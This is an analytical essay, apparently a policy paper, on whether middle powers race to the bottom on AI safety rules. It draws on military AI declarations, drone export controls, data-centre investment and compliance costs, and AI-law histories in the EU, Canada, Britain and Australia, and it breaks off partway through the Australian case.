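Abiri also disputes the assumption that safety rules slow developers down a lot. He says that companies report smoother development under well-designed governance, and that clear rules reduce uncertainty for investors. He compares AI to cars, where environmental standards did not destroy the industry and, in his view, helped create Tesla and BYD. This seems to me the weakest part of his case, because much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. The effects of emissions rules are a poor guide to how delaying a model's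 release for a month of testing would affect its developer.

Abiri argues that racing ahead makes a country less safe overall. In the short term, deregulation leaves countries more exposed to cyberattacks and mass-produced disinformation. Later it makes biological weapons easier to develop, and eventually it encourages states to deploy very capable systems that they cannot control. Because rivals also deregulate, every country ends up more vulnerable.

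Jervis's article, written decades before the AI debate, contains the best reply to Abiri. In a prisoner's dilemma, the players do better if all are restrained than if all are reckless, but each player still does better by being reckless. A government can therefore accept Abiri's argument that every state loses when all deregulate and still conclude that it would be even worse off as the only cautious country. Even a short lead may be enough to win if attack has the advantage, because a war could be over before the slower side catches up.

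Much of the disagreement depends on how much a safety rule slows a country's program and how much harm a rival could do during the months it is ahead. If the rule barely slows the program, there is hardly a dilemma, because the country gives up almost nothing by keeping it. Being behind is also less harmful if capabilities spread within months, and Jervis's advice would then be to wait and see.

Abiri focuses on the United States and China, but his argument is stronger for most middle powers because they are too far behind for deregulation to win them a lead in frontier AI. The security dilemma is a serious objection when a middle power has a hostile neighbour with similar AI capabilities. Even then, it supports faster work on particular weapons much more than looser rules for chatbots or hospital software.

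### Who signed the military AI declarations

Middle powers created the main voluntary commitments on military AI. The Netherlands and South Korea launched the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). More than 50 countries endorsed the document from the first summit, held in The Hague in 2023, and more than 60 endorsed the one from Seoul in 2024, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from the Singapore research institute RSIS.

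Support then fell at the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS counted 40 signatories later that month, and the Spanish foreign ministry's list for the REAIM 2026 Summit's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) names 45. The United States had endorsed both earlier documents and China the first, but neither endorsed this one.

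Many of the middle powers with the most dangerous neighbours signed, which counts against the idea that fear of neighbours keeps countries from signing. Ukraine, South Korea, Pakistan, Greece and Turkey are on the list. India, Israel, Brazil, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not, although this does not show that they all attended and refused. Armenia signed, but Azerbaijan is not on the list. Pakistan and Armenia are each the weaker side in a long rivalry, which may make common rules more attractive to them, but two cases are too few to establish a pattern.

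Tension between the United States and Europe may also explain the low number of signatories. In the Reuters report *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) cites several attendees and delegates at the summit who said this tension had made some countries hesitant to sign. That tension involves a superpower and would have existed without any rivalry between middle powers.

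Signing also commits governments to little. The declaration's 20 principles, which include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, risk assessment and robust testing, have no legal force. Its call for governments to share information about their oversight applies only "where consistent with national security". The declaration leaves out an expert commission's proposal for a binding agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

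RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. They include Britain, France, India and Pakistan, all middle powers in AI. The vote fits Jervis's theory, but only India and Pakistan are clearly arming against another middle power. Britain and France are mainly concerned about Russia, and India is also concerned about China.

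### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The Geneva talks were about binding rules, so governments had more at stake. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, met to decide whether to negotiate on weapons that can find and attack targets with little human oversight. Seven countries proposed negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

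Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Britain did not back an October statement in which 50 states, including France, Germany and Italy, called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a summary of reporting in The Guardian.

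The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how states cut back the text during the final night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so he is not neutral, but his account is detailed. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. The states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding.

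Most middle powers were therefore asking for stricter rules in an area where the security dilemma should make them reluctant. Israel is the clearest exception. Russia may be another, since it hosts no frontier developer and could count as a middle power in AI, but it negotiates over weapons as a nuclear superpower. Either way, nothing in these accounts suggests that competition between middle powers such as South Korea and Turkey stopped the treaty.

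Governments in the majority may support a ban because they expect Russia to veto it, which would let them get credit for restraint and keep their weapons programs.

### Armed drones and the competition to supply them

Arms exports are a tougher test, and armed drones are the obvious precedent. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement that supplier states set up in 1987, covers drones as well as missiles. Its members apply a strong presumption against exporting any system that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. This restriction covered large American drones such as the Reaper, and for years the United States sold armed drones only to a few close allies.

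Countries that could not buy armed drones from the United States turned to other suppliers. China, which is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, sold them to Jordan, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Israel, which is also not a member but says it follows the guidelines, sold attack drones to India and Azerbaijan. Turkey developed its own after failing to get them from the United States, and became a major exporter. It sold the Bayraktar TB2 to Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, among many others. Turkey is a member of the regime, but the TB2 carries only about 150 kilograms, which is under the regime's payload limit.

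In July 2020, the United States loosened its policy by no longer applying the presumption of denial to exports of drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour, which include the Reaper. The White House complained that the old standards gave countries outside the regime an unfair advantage. This looks a lot like a race to the bottom, in which a seller holds back, loses customers to less scrupulous rivals and then relaxes its own rules.

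But the case is limited evidence about middle powers, because China did much of the early selling and it was the United States that loosened its policy. American manufacturers also wanted the business, and the US government wanted closer ties with the buyers. Turkey and Israel gave buyers more choice, but it is hard to show that the United States would have kept its earlier policy if China had been the only other seller.

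The precedent is more useful as a warning about how suppliers respond to a threshold. Payload and range are easy to measure, yet Turkey could build a very effective weapon well below the limit. A rule for AI models based on training compute would have the same weakness, because a middle power seeking customers could offer a capable military model just under the threshold.

The drone rules also covered who may buy a weapon, but hardly addressed how well its maker had tested it. Competition between drone suppliers weakened restraint on sales, but we can infer little from this about whether rivalry led Turkish or Israeli engineers to test their drones less carefully.

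## Whether governments win investment by loosening safety rules

Governments compete for AI companies as well as for weapons customers, and they compete hardest for data centres. Regulatory competition means setting rules partly to attract or keep firms that could go elsewhere. The fear is that it leads to a race to the bottom, in which each government lowers its standards because the others do or might, and all end up with weaker standards than they would have chosen together.

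### When loosening a rule pays

Suppose two countries want the same data centre, which is worth 10 to each, and each values its own strict safety rule at 4. If both keep their rules, each has an even chance of winning the data centre and can expect 5 + 4 = 9. If only one drops its rule, it wins the data centre and gets 10, while the other gets 4. If both drop their rules, each again has an even chance and can expect 5. Each country does better by dropping its rule whatever the other does (10 rather than 9, or 5 rather than 4), so both drop their rules and can expect 5 instead of 9.

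Loosening a safety rule is only worthwhile if the rule has a large effect on where the investor goes. Suppose the investment is worth 10 to a country and the rule is worth 4. If dropping the rule raises the country's chance of winning the investment from 50 to 52 percent, the country gains 0.2 on average and loses 4. Dropping it would have to raise that chance by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile.

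A safety rule can have an effect that large only if the firm is able to move and complying with the rule makes up a large part of its costs. The rule must also apply based on where the firm produces, because a firm can't escape a rule about what it sells in a country by making the product elsewhere.

American company law meets these conditions unusually well. A company can incorporate in one state and do business in all the others, so its managers can pick the law they like best. New Jersey attracted many large companies this way in the late nineteenth century. When it tightened its law in 1913, companies moved to Delaware, where most of the biggest American firms are still incorporated. The political scientist David Vogel called this kind of downward pressure on standards the Delaware effect, although legal scholars still disagree about whether Delaware's law is lax or just good.

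Vogel's example of the opposite was California, which set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers in Michigan and Japan had to meet the limits to sell there, and once they were building cleaner cars, they had less reason to fight the same limits elsewhere. Other states then adopted California's standards. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) also cites research in which regulatory competition raised the level of regulation.

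### Labour rights, pollution and ships

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades, with mixed results. In *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011) studied 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. They scored each country on workers' collective rights, such as the right to strike, using an index of 37 kinds of violation. They estimated how each country's score depended on the average score of the others, giving larger economies more weight and accounting for countries' influence on each other.

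When all other countries lowered their labor standards scores by one point, a country lowered its own by about 0.41. A typical fall elsewhere (one standard deviation) reduced a country's score by 3.8 percent. The effect was clearer in practices (actual violations) than in laws, where it was not statistically significant under the main weighting. It was also concentrated among countries with weak standards, whose scores fell by 5.1 percent. Countries with stronger standards showed a small decline in practices only. The published version, *A race to the bottom in labor standards?* (2013), covers 135 countries and reaches much the same conclusions.

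The positive estimate could reflect either a race downwards or countries copying each other's improvements. Davies and Vadlamannati infer a downward race because scores were falling over the period. When they allowed each year its own effect instead of assuming a steady trend, the coefficient became strongly negative (−5.8), which they attribute to a bias built into using year effects.

To deal with the direction problem, Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested whether countries respond specifically when their rivals' labour practices get worse. They found no race to the bottom in two samples covering most of the world over nearly three decades. But they studied competition between exporters and say that competition for foreign investment needs its own test, so both findings can be right.

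Pollution control in the United States is a good test because firms can move easily between states, which enforce many of the same federal laws. In *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, Konisky (2007) looked at how strictly states enforced air, water and hazardous waste rules from 1985 to 2000. States clearly adjusted their enforcement in response to that of the states they competed with for investment. But Konisky did not find the pattern that a race to the bottom requires, in which a state follows laxer rivals and ignores stricter ones.

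With more data, Konisky and Woods did find the lopsided reaction. *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited* used 35 years of enforcement records for surface mining and air pollution. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, also found that economic competition between states helped spread laws that forbid a state's environmental agency from being stricter than federal law requires. The evidence is weaker for competition between countries. Frankel's (2003) survey of the research, *The Environment and Globalization*, found little statistical evidence that openness to trade undermines environmental regulation on average.

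An average can hide countries that never raised their standards. Gareth Porter argued in 1999 that some developing countries are "stuck at the bottom" because each fears losing investors if it tightens its pollution rules alone. Other researchers call this a regulatory chill. It is hard to measure because the evidence would be laws that nobody passed, but it describes the risk in AI better than governments loosening their rules does, since most middle powers have few binding AI rules to weaken.

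In shipping, governments have partly fixed the problem of countries attracting business through light safety enforcement. A shipowner can register a vessel in a country it has no other connection to, and that country is responsible for enforcing safety rules on board. Changing flags takes little more than paperwork, so Panama and Liberia built large registries by offering low taxes and, for a long time, light enforcement. In 1978 the Liberian-flagged tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany. Four years later, fourteen European countries agreed to coordinate their inspections of foreign ships in their ports.

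Inspectors at ports such as Rotterdam can detain an unsafe ship until the owner repairs it, whatever flag it flies, and they inspect ships from flags with bad records more often. Flags of convenience are still popular, but a very lax one now means delays and extra expense for shipowners.

### Whether AI developers can move away from a safety rule

Companies have considerable freedom over where to build data centres. Rice Business' *What Really Drives Data Center Location Decisions in the U.S.?* summarises a study by Tommy Pan Fang and Shane Greenstein, who found that big cloud companies concentrate their sites where power, land and construction are cheap, because they can serve most customers from a distance. Many AI tasks can also run far from users, though hospitals and trading firms need computers nearby. BTW Media reports that power shortages in Frankfurt and Singapore are pushing demand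 towards places such as Johor in Malaysia, Bangkok, Spain and the Nordic countries. Most of these places are in middle powers, which therefore compete with each other for data centres.

Moving the data centre does little to change the rules for the model, though. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A developer that trains its model in Johor has to meet the same requirements to sell it in Europe as one that trains in Frankfurt.

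The strictest duties also apply to few companies. The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, has a safety chapter for models that could pose "systemic risk". Interface, a think tank, reports that the code's drafters expected the chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers at any time. Most firms that build or operate data centres are not among them.

Safety rules for computing providers are easier to escape than rules on sales. A government could require data centres to identify customers that train very large models and to report the training runs. A developer that objected could rent computers in the next country and sell the finished model in both countries. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's failed Senate Bill 1047 would have put duties on computing providers as well as developers, while the state's later law covers only developers. Middle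 powers are much more exposed to a race to the bottom if they regulate training through the data centres they host than if they regulate sales.

Copyright is similar, because the legality of copying books and images to train a model usually depends on where the copying happens. Japan in 2018 and Singapore in 2021 adopted broad exceptions that allow it. To try to stop companies from benefiting by training elsewhere, the EU requires everyone who sells a general-purpose model in its market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

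### What a safety rule costs compared with electricity

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year. If electricity costs $20 per MWh less in one country than in another, the operator saves about $17.5 million a year by choosing the cheaper one. For a gigawatt site, the saving would be ten times as large.

The most useful estimate of the cost of model-safety rules comes from a think tank that supports them. In The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), researchers priced the strictest draft of the EU's rules for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, they estimated:

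- about €644,000 for internal evaluations
- about €410,000 for external evaluations
- €360,000 for technical documentation and quality management

The cost comes to about €1.4 million per model, or 0.07 percent of an investment of almost €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power, the cost would be about €0.8 million, or 1.34 percent of that model's smaller investment.

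If a developer releases one such model a year, a saving of $20 per MWh on electricity at a single 100-megawatt site is worth roughly ten times the cost of compliance. A saving of about $2 per MWh would offset that cost. A government that wants the data centre would therefore do much better by improving its electricity grid than by loosening its safety law.

The estimate is rough. It covers a draft, not the final law, and The Future Society used it to argue for stricter rules. The think tank AEI, in an analysis of American AI bills, calls compliance-cost estimates in general "notoriously unreliable". But frontier training is so expensive that even a large error would barely change the comparison. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections that training a frontier model will cost one to three billion dollars in late 2027. If compliance cost ten times what The Future Society estimated, it would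 still be less than 2 percent of the cost of training a billion-dollar model.

More seriously, the estimate includes salaries and fees but not the cost of delay. It assumes that the internal evaluation of the largest models takes more than five months. Companies can do some of that work during training, but if testing delayed the release of a model that earns $1 billion a year by one month, it would defer about $83 million in revenue. That would give a developer good reason to lobby against the rule but little reason to move, because under a law like the EU's the delay applies to sales in Europe wherever the developer trains the model.

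*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites much higher estimates, in which the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 per system and add up to 17 percent to development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces the 17 percent figure to a 2021 study. That study cannot have measured the cost of the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, because the draft Act did not yet include them.

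The high figures are more plausible for small companies. A cost of €400,000 is 17 percent of a system that costs €2.4 million to develop, but only 0.02 percent of a €2 billion model. Local start-ups therefore have the best reason to complain about compliance costs, but they are usually less able to move abroad than a large American developer. Their complaints are more likely to affect policy through lobbying at home than through threats to leave.

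### What governments offer instead

India's 2026–27 budget contains one of the most generous offers. Foreign cloud companies that serve customers abroad from Indian data centres will pay no Indian tax on that income until 2047 if they meet certain conditions. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller and remain taxable. The government's Press Information Bureau release *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) says that countries are competing for large data centres and that the tax holiday is meant to give investors long-term certainty.

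Governments have a lot of investment to compete for. The bureau cites UN figures showing that data centres made up more than a fifth of the value of the world's greenfield investment projects in 2025, with over $270 billion announced. India has nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. The explanation of the tax holiday covers semiconductors, cloud capacity and profit margins, but includes no offer of looser rules on model safety.

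Other governments offer faster permits or access to power. A US executive order speeds up federal permits for data-centre projects that need more than 100 megawatts. Britain has promised faster grid connections to strategically important data centres, with conditions attached. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that uncertainty about those conditions could complicate investment. The British policy shows that a government with something scarce to offer can ask for something in return, which could in principle include safety commitments.

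Governments sometimes loosen rules for the industry. In an essay for the Bennett School, Coyle criticises Britain for choosing AI as a growth sector while signalling that it will enforce competition law less vigorously against dominant technology companies. That might well please investors, but she attributes the dilemma mainly to American political support for those companies, and competition law does not regulate model safety.

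### What investors say they want

Farris, Conrad and colleagues (2026) asked more than 100 American data-centre experts and executives to choose up to three of the biggest obstacles to building data centres. The law firm Foley & Lardner published the survey in early 2026 in its *2026 Data Center Development Report*.

| Obstacle | Today | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy availability and redundancy | 48% | 54% |
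| Supply chain issues | 38% | 20% |
| Construction costs | 36% | 18% |
| Labour and workforce availability | 31% | 25% |
| Permitting | 26% | 16% |
| Water availability and restrictions | 10% | 25% |
| Community opposition | 8% | 10% |

The survey did not list model-safety rules as an option, so their absence from the table proves very little. It does show many practical problems that a government could solve before changing its AI law. The property company CBRE found a similar pattern among investors, whose favourite North American markets mostly have available land, relatively cheap power and state tax incentives.

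Tax incentives may matter less than governments think. Pan Fang and Greenstein's work suggests that reliable power, water and fast networks do more to attract data centres. Their data are from 2018 and 2019, before the AI boom, and cover only the United States. But power has become harder to get since then, so it probably matters more now.

Two British projects give more direct evidence about a middle power. In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, which was to start with 8,000 advanced chips and could have grown to 31,000. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026), the company says it will go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allow. OpenAI did want looser rules, but mainly on copyright. According to Computer Weekly, it was concerned about the government's position on AI training, which had become less favourable after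 protests by musicians and other artists. The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026) also lists copyright and electricity costs as the obstacles.

The second project failed solely because of electricity delays. Microsoft was due to be the main tenant of a £2 billion data centre in Loughton, Essex, but the grid connection was delayed until the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Patrizio's *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays* (2026) reported that Microsoft pulled out in October.

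Local politics can also raise standards. The legal scholar Peter Swire describes "not in my back yard" opposition as a race to the bottom in reverse, in which places compete to keep unwanted projects out. Residents who object to a data centre's water use or its effect on electricity bills may get tougher local rules, but their opposition is unlikely to lead to better tests for dangerous model capabilities, because the risks from those capabilities don't depend on living nearby.

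### Threats to leave and products held back

The best evidence that looser safety rules attract investment comes from AI companies. According to Abiri, OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave, and OpenAI later agreed to follow the EU's Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign the code, saying Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, according to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*.

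Companies have also carried out some of their threats. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU because of the "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Apple delayed its Apple Intelligence features there that year. These decisions kept products from European users, so the EU's rules clearly have drawbacks. But Meta's dispute was mainly about using personal data for training, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for large platforms. Neither company was trying to avoid a safety test, and neither case shows that a country with looser rules gained a data centre.

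The risk that developers will withhold a product is greater for small countries. If complying with a country's own safety rule costs €1.4 million, a developer needs to earn about €0.28 per person to cover it in a country of 5 million people, but only about a third of a cent per person in the EU, which has about 450 million. A small middle power therefore has a reason to adopt rules that developers already follow elsewhere, which saves developers the extra cost without lowering the standard.

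A race to the bottom could still happen if governments wrongly believe that loosening safety rules attracts investment. Davies and Vadlamannati make this point about labour standards, and it is a serious one for AI because ministers hear a lot from companies about the cost of regulation and can't easily check what they're told. Their finding about enforcement is also a warning, because a government that wanted to please investors might keep its AI law but leave the regulator short of staff, which a comparison of laws alone would miss.

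Australia's planned evaluation requirement may soon provide a better test than any of these, because the government is also trying to attract frontier developers. If Parliament passes the law in 2027, researchers will be able to see whether developers cancel their Australian data centres, and whether those that do blame the evaluations or the price of electricity.

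## Where industrial policy has weakened or delayed AI law

A government building up its own AI industry may weaken a safety law to protect domestic firms, even if no foreign investor threatens to leave. Between 2023 and 2025, governments delayed, dropped or tried to dilute AI laws that were planned or under negotiation in the EU, Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia. Ministers often talked about growth or competitiveness, but were vague about whom they were competing with.

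The rivals that ministers named and the companies that benefited help to identify the cause of each decision, since a government protecting a national champion would be expected to cut the rules that apply to that champion. France's campaign against foundation-model rules in 2023 is the best evidence that middle powers compete with each other in this way, and Australia's decision in 2025 is weaker evidence. Other causes better explain the remaining decisions.

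### The 2023 fight over foundation models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, had no separate rules for the foundation models behind chatbots. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament voted to add some. Developers would have had to look for foreseeable risks, involve independent experts in testing and register their models in an EU database. By autumn, negotiators were moving towards a tiered system, with the heaviest duties for the most powerful models.

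France, Germany and Italy refused to accept binding rules for foundation models, and a negotiating meeting on 10 November broke down. Later that month the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" instead. Developers would describe each model publicly and follow a code of conduct, with no penalties at first for breaking it.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against the rules. Mistral was especially well connected because Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, advised the company and owned shares in it.

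The German digital minister, Volker Wissing, said that Europe had to regulate AI applications, not the technology, if it wanted to play in the top AI league worldwide. A reasonable argument for this is that the same model can write poems or screen job applicants, and only some uses are risky. But a small company that builds a product on someone else's model usually can't examine how the developer trained it or fix a dangerous flaw. Rules that cover only applications would make that company responsible for problems that only the developer can solve.

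On 11 December, three days after negotiators reached a deal, President Emmanuel Macron said that France was neck and neck with the British, who would not have such rules for foundation models. This is the clearest case of a leader citing another middle power's laxer rules as a reason to object to his own. He also said that they were all far behind the Americans and the Chinese, so Britain was not his main concern.

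The rules France opposed would have applied directly to Mistral, its national champion, so protecting the company is the most obvious motive. Competition with Britain probably strengthened that motive. The two are hard to separate, because a government has more reason to protect a company from a rule that the company's rivals don't have to follow.

The campaign had limited success. The final Act included binding duties for general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable, and these have applied since August 2025. The Act exempted developers of open-weight models from some of the paperwork, which suited Mistral, and companies can use a code of practice to show that they comply. Mistral and Aleph Alpha both signed the code in 2025.

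The case for protecting Mistral and Aleph Alpha also weakened quickly. In February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. This annoyed legislators who had heard that lighter rules would protect a European alternative to the American companies. Aleph Alpha moved away from competing to build large models later that year.

### The Digital Omnibus on AI

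The EU later delayed a different part of the AI Act, which covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants and deciding who gets credit. Companies that make these systems must manage their risks and keep records, among other duties. Most of the duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed changing the dates through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act.

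The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the regulation's publication on 24 July as last-minute. According to the law firm Cooley, it took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The table combines dates from the Slovenian regulator AKOS and the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) with the Act's original timetable.

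| Rules | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Two new prohibitions | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

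The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for most systems and 12 months for products, but didn't repeal them. It also added two prohibitions to the law.

According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, part of the official reason for the delay was that companies should have technical standards and guidelines before they have to comply. The European standards bodies had missed their 2025 deadline, which was a real problem because a company can't easily prove its hiring software is accurate enough if nobody has settled how to measure accuracy.

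But this explanation does not fully account for the final dates. The Commission had proposed to start the duties once it judged that the standards and other support were ready, and no later than December 2027 and August 2028. Legislators removed that mechanism, as A&O Shearman notes, and made those latest dates the fixed start dates. Companies can now plan with more certainty, but the duties will not start sooner even if the standards are ready sooner.

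Pressure from European companies probably explains much of the rest. In July 2025 more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission refused to pause the model duties, which took effect the next month, but in November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules. Manufacturers and banks got most of what they wanted, but Mistral, as a model developer, did not.

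American pressure explains the outcome less well. The Omnibus left in place the EU's rules on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American developers and which the US government and several American companies had criticised. If the EU had mainly wanted to please Washington, those were the obvious rules to cut. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus also gave a larger enforcement role to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers of these models. American companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe still benefit from the delay, so the US may have had some influence.

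The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, calls the Digital Omnibus deregulatory and says that governments too often weaken their standards when companies threaten to move capital. Most of its examples, such as a narrower definition of personal data, come from a companion proposal on data law. They don't show that the EU weakened its safety rules for the most capable models.

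There is little sign that other middle powers influenced the decision. Europe's debate about competitiveness has mostly compared the EU with the United States and China, especially since a 2024 report by the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi. South Korea, one of the EU's more plausible middle-power rivals, brought its own AI law into force in January 2026. The Omnibus is therefore good evidence that domestic industry can delay a safety law, but it does little to show that middle powers are in a race with each other.

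### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada has never had a general AI law. In June 2022 its government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) as part of Bill C-27, a larger privacy bill. AIDA would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, with fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue for the worst offences. In November 2023 the government proposed amendments that would have extended it to general-purpose systems.

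The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and had the parliamentary session ended, which cancelled all unfinished government bills. The bill had already been in Parliament for two and a half years, so a less controversial version might have passed in time. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives blames the bill's failure on a consultation that industry dominated and that excluded civil society and workers. Many critics of AIDA thought it was too vague or too weak, so some of the opposition that slowed it came from people who wanted a stronger law.

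Canada was expanding its industrial policy over the same period. Its 2024 budget set aside C$2 billion for AI computing, and in December 2024 the government promised up to C$240 million to help Cohere, the country's best-known model developer, buy computing capacity. The amended bill would have applied to Cohere, so the government had a financial interest in a company it planned to regulate. But this is weak evidence that it let the bill die to benefit Cohere, since the political crisis is enough to explain the timing.

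American pressure doesn't easily explain the timing either, because the bill died two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, but it better explains why the next government didn't bring the bill back. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first AI minister in May 2025, said the country would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation, and pointed out that the United States and China had little interest in accepting constraints. That June, Canada gave up its tax on large digital companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it, so any minister planning to regulate American AI companies would have had reason to expect similar pressure.

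The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives cites a study that found ten American technology lobby groups had made 260 complaints to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Canada, the EU and Brazil were among the main targets. The complaints cover data transfers, digital taxes and cloud services more than model safety, but they give a small country reason to expect similar pressure over any new technology law.

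The think tank also notes that Canada went to the 2026 AI summit in India without a functioning AI law, although 85 percent of Canadians in a recent poll wanted AI regulated. The government's 2026 strategy, "AI for All", is soft law, so it does not replace the duties and fines that AIDA would have imposed. At the summit, Canadian officials discussed technology partnerships with India, and Canada had already formed a technology alliance with Germany. Neither the bill's failure nor the decision not to revive it suggests competition with other middle powers.

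### The postponed British bill

Britain's planned law was much narrower than Canada's. In July 2024 the new Labour government said it would seek to place requirements on companies developing the most powerful AI models. Nearly all of these companies are American-owned, so the bill would have cost British-owned firms very little.

Ministers then kept postponing the bill. In early 2025 British newspapers reported that the government was delaying it to align itself with the Trump administration. Later that year the government was planning a broader bill, partly because of a long dispute with musicians and writers over the use of their work to train AI. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that by October 2026 the government still couldn't agree how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

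The clearest official reason for weakening or delaying AI law came on 6 December 2026, when the UK business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law to slow frontier AI. He warned that such a law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Losing access, he said, would be "counterproductive" (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He noted that the most advanced models appear first in the United States and, after a delay, in China.

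Reynolds didn't name France, Japan or any other middle power. A fear of losing access to the models could include a fear that British companies would fall behind neighbours who kept it, but his argument works even without such neighbours, because Britain would lose the models either way. This makes dependence on foreign developers a better explanation than competition with other middle powers.

An American order cut off Anthropic's customers abroad from two models in June 2026, and a British safety law would neither cause nor prevent another such order. The EU is a better comparison. Its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the main American developers still sell there, although companies have held back some products over other EU rules. Britain, with about 69 million people, is a much smaller market, so developers would lose less by leaving it. A law to slow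 frontier development would also require more of them than EU law does. Reynolds therefore has a reasonable argument against Britain passing a drastic law alone, but a much weaker one against requiring tests and incident reports that developers already provide in Europe.

The British government seems to accept part of this distinction. In October 2026 it proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith (2026) says in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, Britain could gain legal powers over frontier developers without passing the AI bill that ministers promised.

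A committee of MPs from three parties has listed what is still missing. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, it identifies ten gaps in British policy. They include:

- no legal right of access to models for testing
- no mandatory reporting of incidents
- no power to stop a dangerous model

The committee thinks that AI must be trusted before it can spread through the economy, and that recent incidents have damaged that trust. It therefore argues for regulation on grounds of economic growth, while Reynolds argues against it on grounds of access to the best models. Both arguments are about keeping Britain competitive, so the word "competitiveness" is not necessarily evidence of a race to the bottom.

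### How Australia dropped its guardrails

Australia's plan covered far more companies than Britain's. It would have placed duties on both the companies that built high-risk AI systems and those that used them. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, September 2024) proposed ten mandatory guardrails for these systems, including testing before and after release. The department also asked whether the guardrails should apply to general-purpose models. The government could add them to existing laws, pass a framework law or create a single Australian AI Act.

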